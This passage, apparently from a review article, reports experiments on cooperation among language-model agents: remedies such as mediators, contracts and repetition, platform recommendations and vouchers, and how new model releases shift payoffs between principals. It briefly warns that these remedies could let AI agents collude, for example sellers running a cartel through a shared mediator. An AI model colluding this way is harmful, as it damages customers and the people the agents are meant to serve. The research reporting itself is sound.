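In theory, all of these remedies can sustain full cooperation, although the version of reputation with shorter records relies on threats that agents might have no incentive to carry out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* stresses how much their effectiveness differed in practice. The order of the top three is uncertain, however, because the averages cover only four games and have reported margins of 14 percentage points for repetition, 8 for mediators and 4 for contracts.

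The contracts' lead over mediators comes almost entirely from the public goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand over their move to the mediator even when the winning plan was good. Only 30% of random groups of three contain neither model, compared with 44% of random pairs, and one refusal can end cooperation for the whole group.

The models also handled reputation badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Giving the models longer records made things worse.

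Contracts raised the total payoff but divided it unevenly. Gemini without reasoning gained 114% of what full cooperation would have added to its payoff, while Claude gained 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice.

### What happens when users choose the model

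Tewolde and colleagues also treated the choice of model as a game. They started with equal numbers of all six agents and simulated 1,000 steps in which the agents that earned more became more common. In one-off play, the share of the possible gain that the agents achieved fell from 7% to 2% as GPT-4o and other more cooperative agents disappeared. The share rose from 59% to 99% with repetition, and to almost 100% with mediators or contracts. The researchers didn't run this test for reputation, because an agent's payoff in that setting depends on a series of partners.

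The remedies also changed which agent a principal would want to send. With a mediator available, a principal who sent GPT-4o into the final population would get only about a quarter of the gain from cooperation, because GPT-4o often fails to hand over its move to the mediator. A principal who sent Gemini without reasoning would get the full gain. In the earlier choice between a caring and a selfish agent, the selfish one had always been better.

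An agent's early success could be misleading. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B started as the second-best earner but ended as the second-worst once the mix of other agents had changed.

These results probably overstate what the remedies would achieve in a real market. The mediators and contracts cost nothing to run, always worked as promised and could observe every move. The agents also chose a single proposal by vote before they played. Tewolde and colleagues note that without a vote, agents facing several similar proposals would struggle to settle on the same one. They also warn that their remedies could help agents collude, so sellers could use the same mediator to run a cartel.

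### Steering the choice of agent

Madmon and Tennenholtz want mediators to intervene earlier, when principals choose their agents. In their contract example, a platform could ban B's market-price tool. This would raise the principals' total payoff but lower B's by 0.05. They acknowledge that such losses may seem unfair, and suggest that a mediator could be required to leave nobody worse off. In this example, A could pay B 0.06 to give up the tool, and after the payment A would still gain 0.66 and B would gain 0.01.

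They then tested two remedies on the GLEE bargaining data, where Alice and Bob's combined payoff without a mediator is about 0.073 above the mean outcome.

The first remedy limits both principals to Google's Gemini models, as a platform that supplies its own models might do. If the platform also removes Gemini 1.5 Flash, Alice chooses Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bob chooses Gemini 2.0 Flash in the new equilibrium, and their combined payoff rises by about 11%. If Gemini 1.5 Flash stays, there is also a second equilibrium in which both choose it and do worse than with no restriction. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that the platform could instead keep all the Gemini models and make the best equilibrium dominant with promises it never has to keep, as in the choice between ordinary language and a structured format.

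The second remedy adds recommendations and vouchers. The platform draws a pair of models at random, using odds that both principals know, and recommends one model to each. Recommendations alone can help when principals need to coordinate. In the language example, the platform could recommend ordinary language to both principals half the time and the structured format to both the rest of the time. Each principal would average 4, and neither would gain by ignoring the advice. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, neither recommendations alone nor any other shared signal would change the outcome.

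In the bargaining game, the platform also gives principals vouchers, such as computing credits, if both follow its advice. The best scheme that Madmon and Tennenholtz found uses only five pairs of models, recommending one pair 65% of the time and another 26%. It raises the combined payoff by about 30%, to 0.095. The vouchers cost about 0.007, or 10% of the original combined payoff.

How large this gain is depends on who counts:

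| Who counts | Total | Change from 0.073 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob, including their vouchers | 0.103 | +39% |
| Alice, Bob and the platform | 0.095 | +30% |
| The same, if the vouchers are worth nothing to Alice and Bob | 0.088 | +20% |

The percentages look large partly because the baseline is small. Limiting users to Gemini models raises the combined payoff by about 0.008, but the standard error for a single pairing of models is roughly 0.01, so chance could account for the whole improvement. The recommendations add about 0.022, but the platform used the same noisy estimates to choose the pairs and to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Neither remedy has been tried on new games.

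A platform would also need to know the payoffs to design either scheme, and would have to update them whenever a new model came out.

### When a new model changes the rules

Shapira and colleagues found in simulations that releasing a model can help one principal and hurt the other, even if nobody ends up using the model and the regulator updates the rules after each release. They call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

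In the example described earlier, the regulator wants an equal split, and Alice adds Gemini 1.5 Pro to the four models already available. The fuller figures show how much the change of rules achieves:

| | Alice | Bob | Total | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the release** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.000 |
| **After the release, old rules** | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.976 |
| **After the release, new rules** | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.990 |

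The new rules, which let each side know how much the other loses from delay, restore most of the lost combined payoff and give Bob 0.46 instead of 0.40. The release's lasting effect is mainly to move money from Bob to Alice, and their combined payoff falls by only 0.01.

In this case, the regulator could restore the original outcome by banning the new model. But when Shapira and colleagues let the regulator ban one model of its choice, the effect became more common. With a regulator that maximises fairness, the effect's share of the releases that helped one principal and hurt the other rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining, and from 12.8% to 23.3% in a game where a buyer and seller negotiate a price. The share also rose in every other setting they tested.

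This happens because a regulator with more options is more likely to change its choice after a release. For bargaining, it can choose among eight sets of rules. If it can also ban one of four models, or none, it has 40 combinations. A fifth model raises that to 48, and the best combination may involve different rules and a ban on a different, older model. As the number of models the regulator can ban increases, the effect eventually becomes less common, because the regulator can remove most of the models that would cause trouble.

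For any given set of models, a regulator that can ban models does at least as well by its own measure as one that can't, because it can choose not to use the power. If it hadn't already banned another model, it could also undo a release completely. The higher rate means that releases more often shift money between Alice and Bob in this way, not that total welfare falls more often.

The finding is a bigger problem for a regulator that never updates its rules. After 43% to 53% of releases, the old rules were no longer the best. These figures come from simulated releases of 13 older models, with a regulator that knew every payoff, so they don't show how often this happens in real markets.

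### Whether markets would correct themselves

Madmon and Tennenholtz consider the objection that intervention is unnecessary because the market will correct itself as principals who get poor results switch agents and developers respond. On this view, a mediator could interfere with that correction by discouraging experiments, making agents more alike or prompting new kinds of strategic behaviour. They reply that mediation isn't always needed, and that researchers should develop ways to tell when it is. They suggest looking for markets where some participants have much more information, power or computing capacity than others. They also want mediators to explain their decisions, so that those affected can judge whether the intervention is justified.

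The experiments support each side in different settings. In CoopEval's one-off games, competition alone made outcomes worse when users could switch to models that earned more. When agents met repeatedly, the same process led to almost full cooperation without a mediator, contract or payment. Cooperative agents also did well in most of the simulated populations where agents played each other for 1,000 rounds.

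The case for a mediator is therefore strongest when the parties are unlikely to meet again, as in the sale of a used bicycle. It is weaker for two firms that deal with each other every day. If those firms are competing sellers, a mediator that helped them cooperate could also harm their customers.
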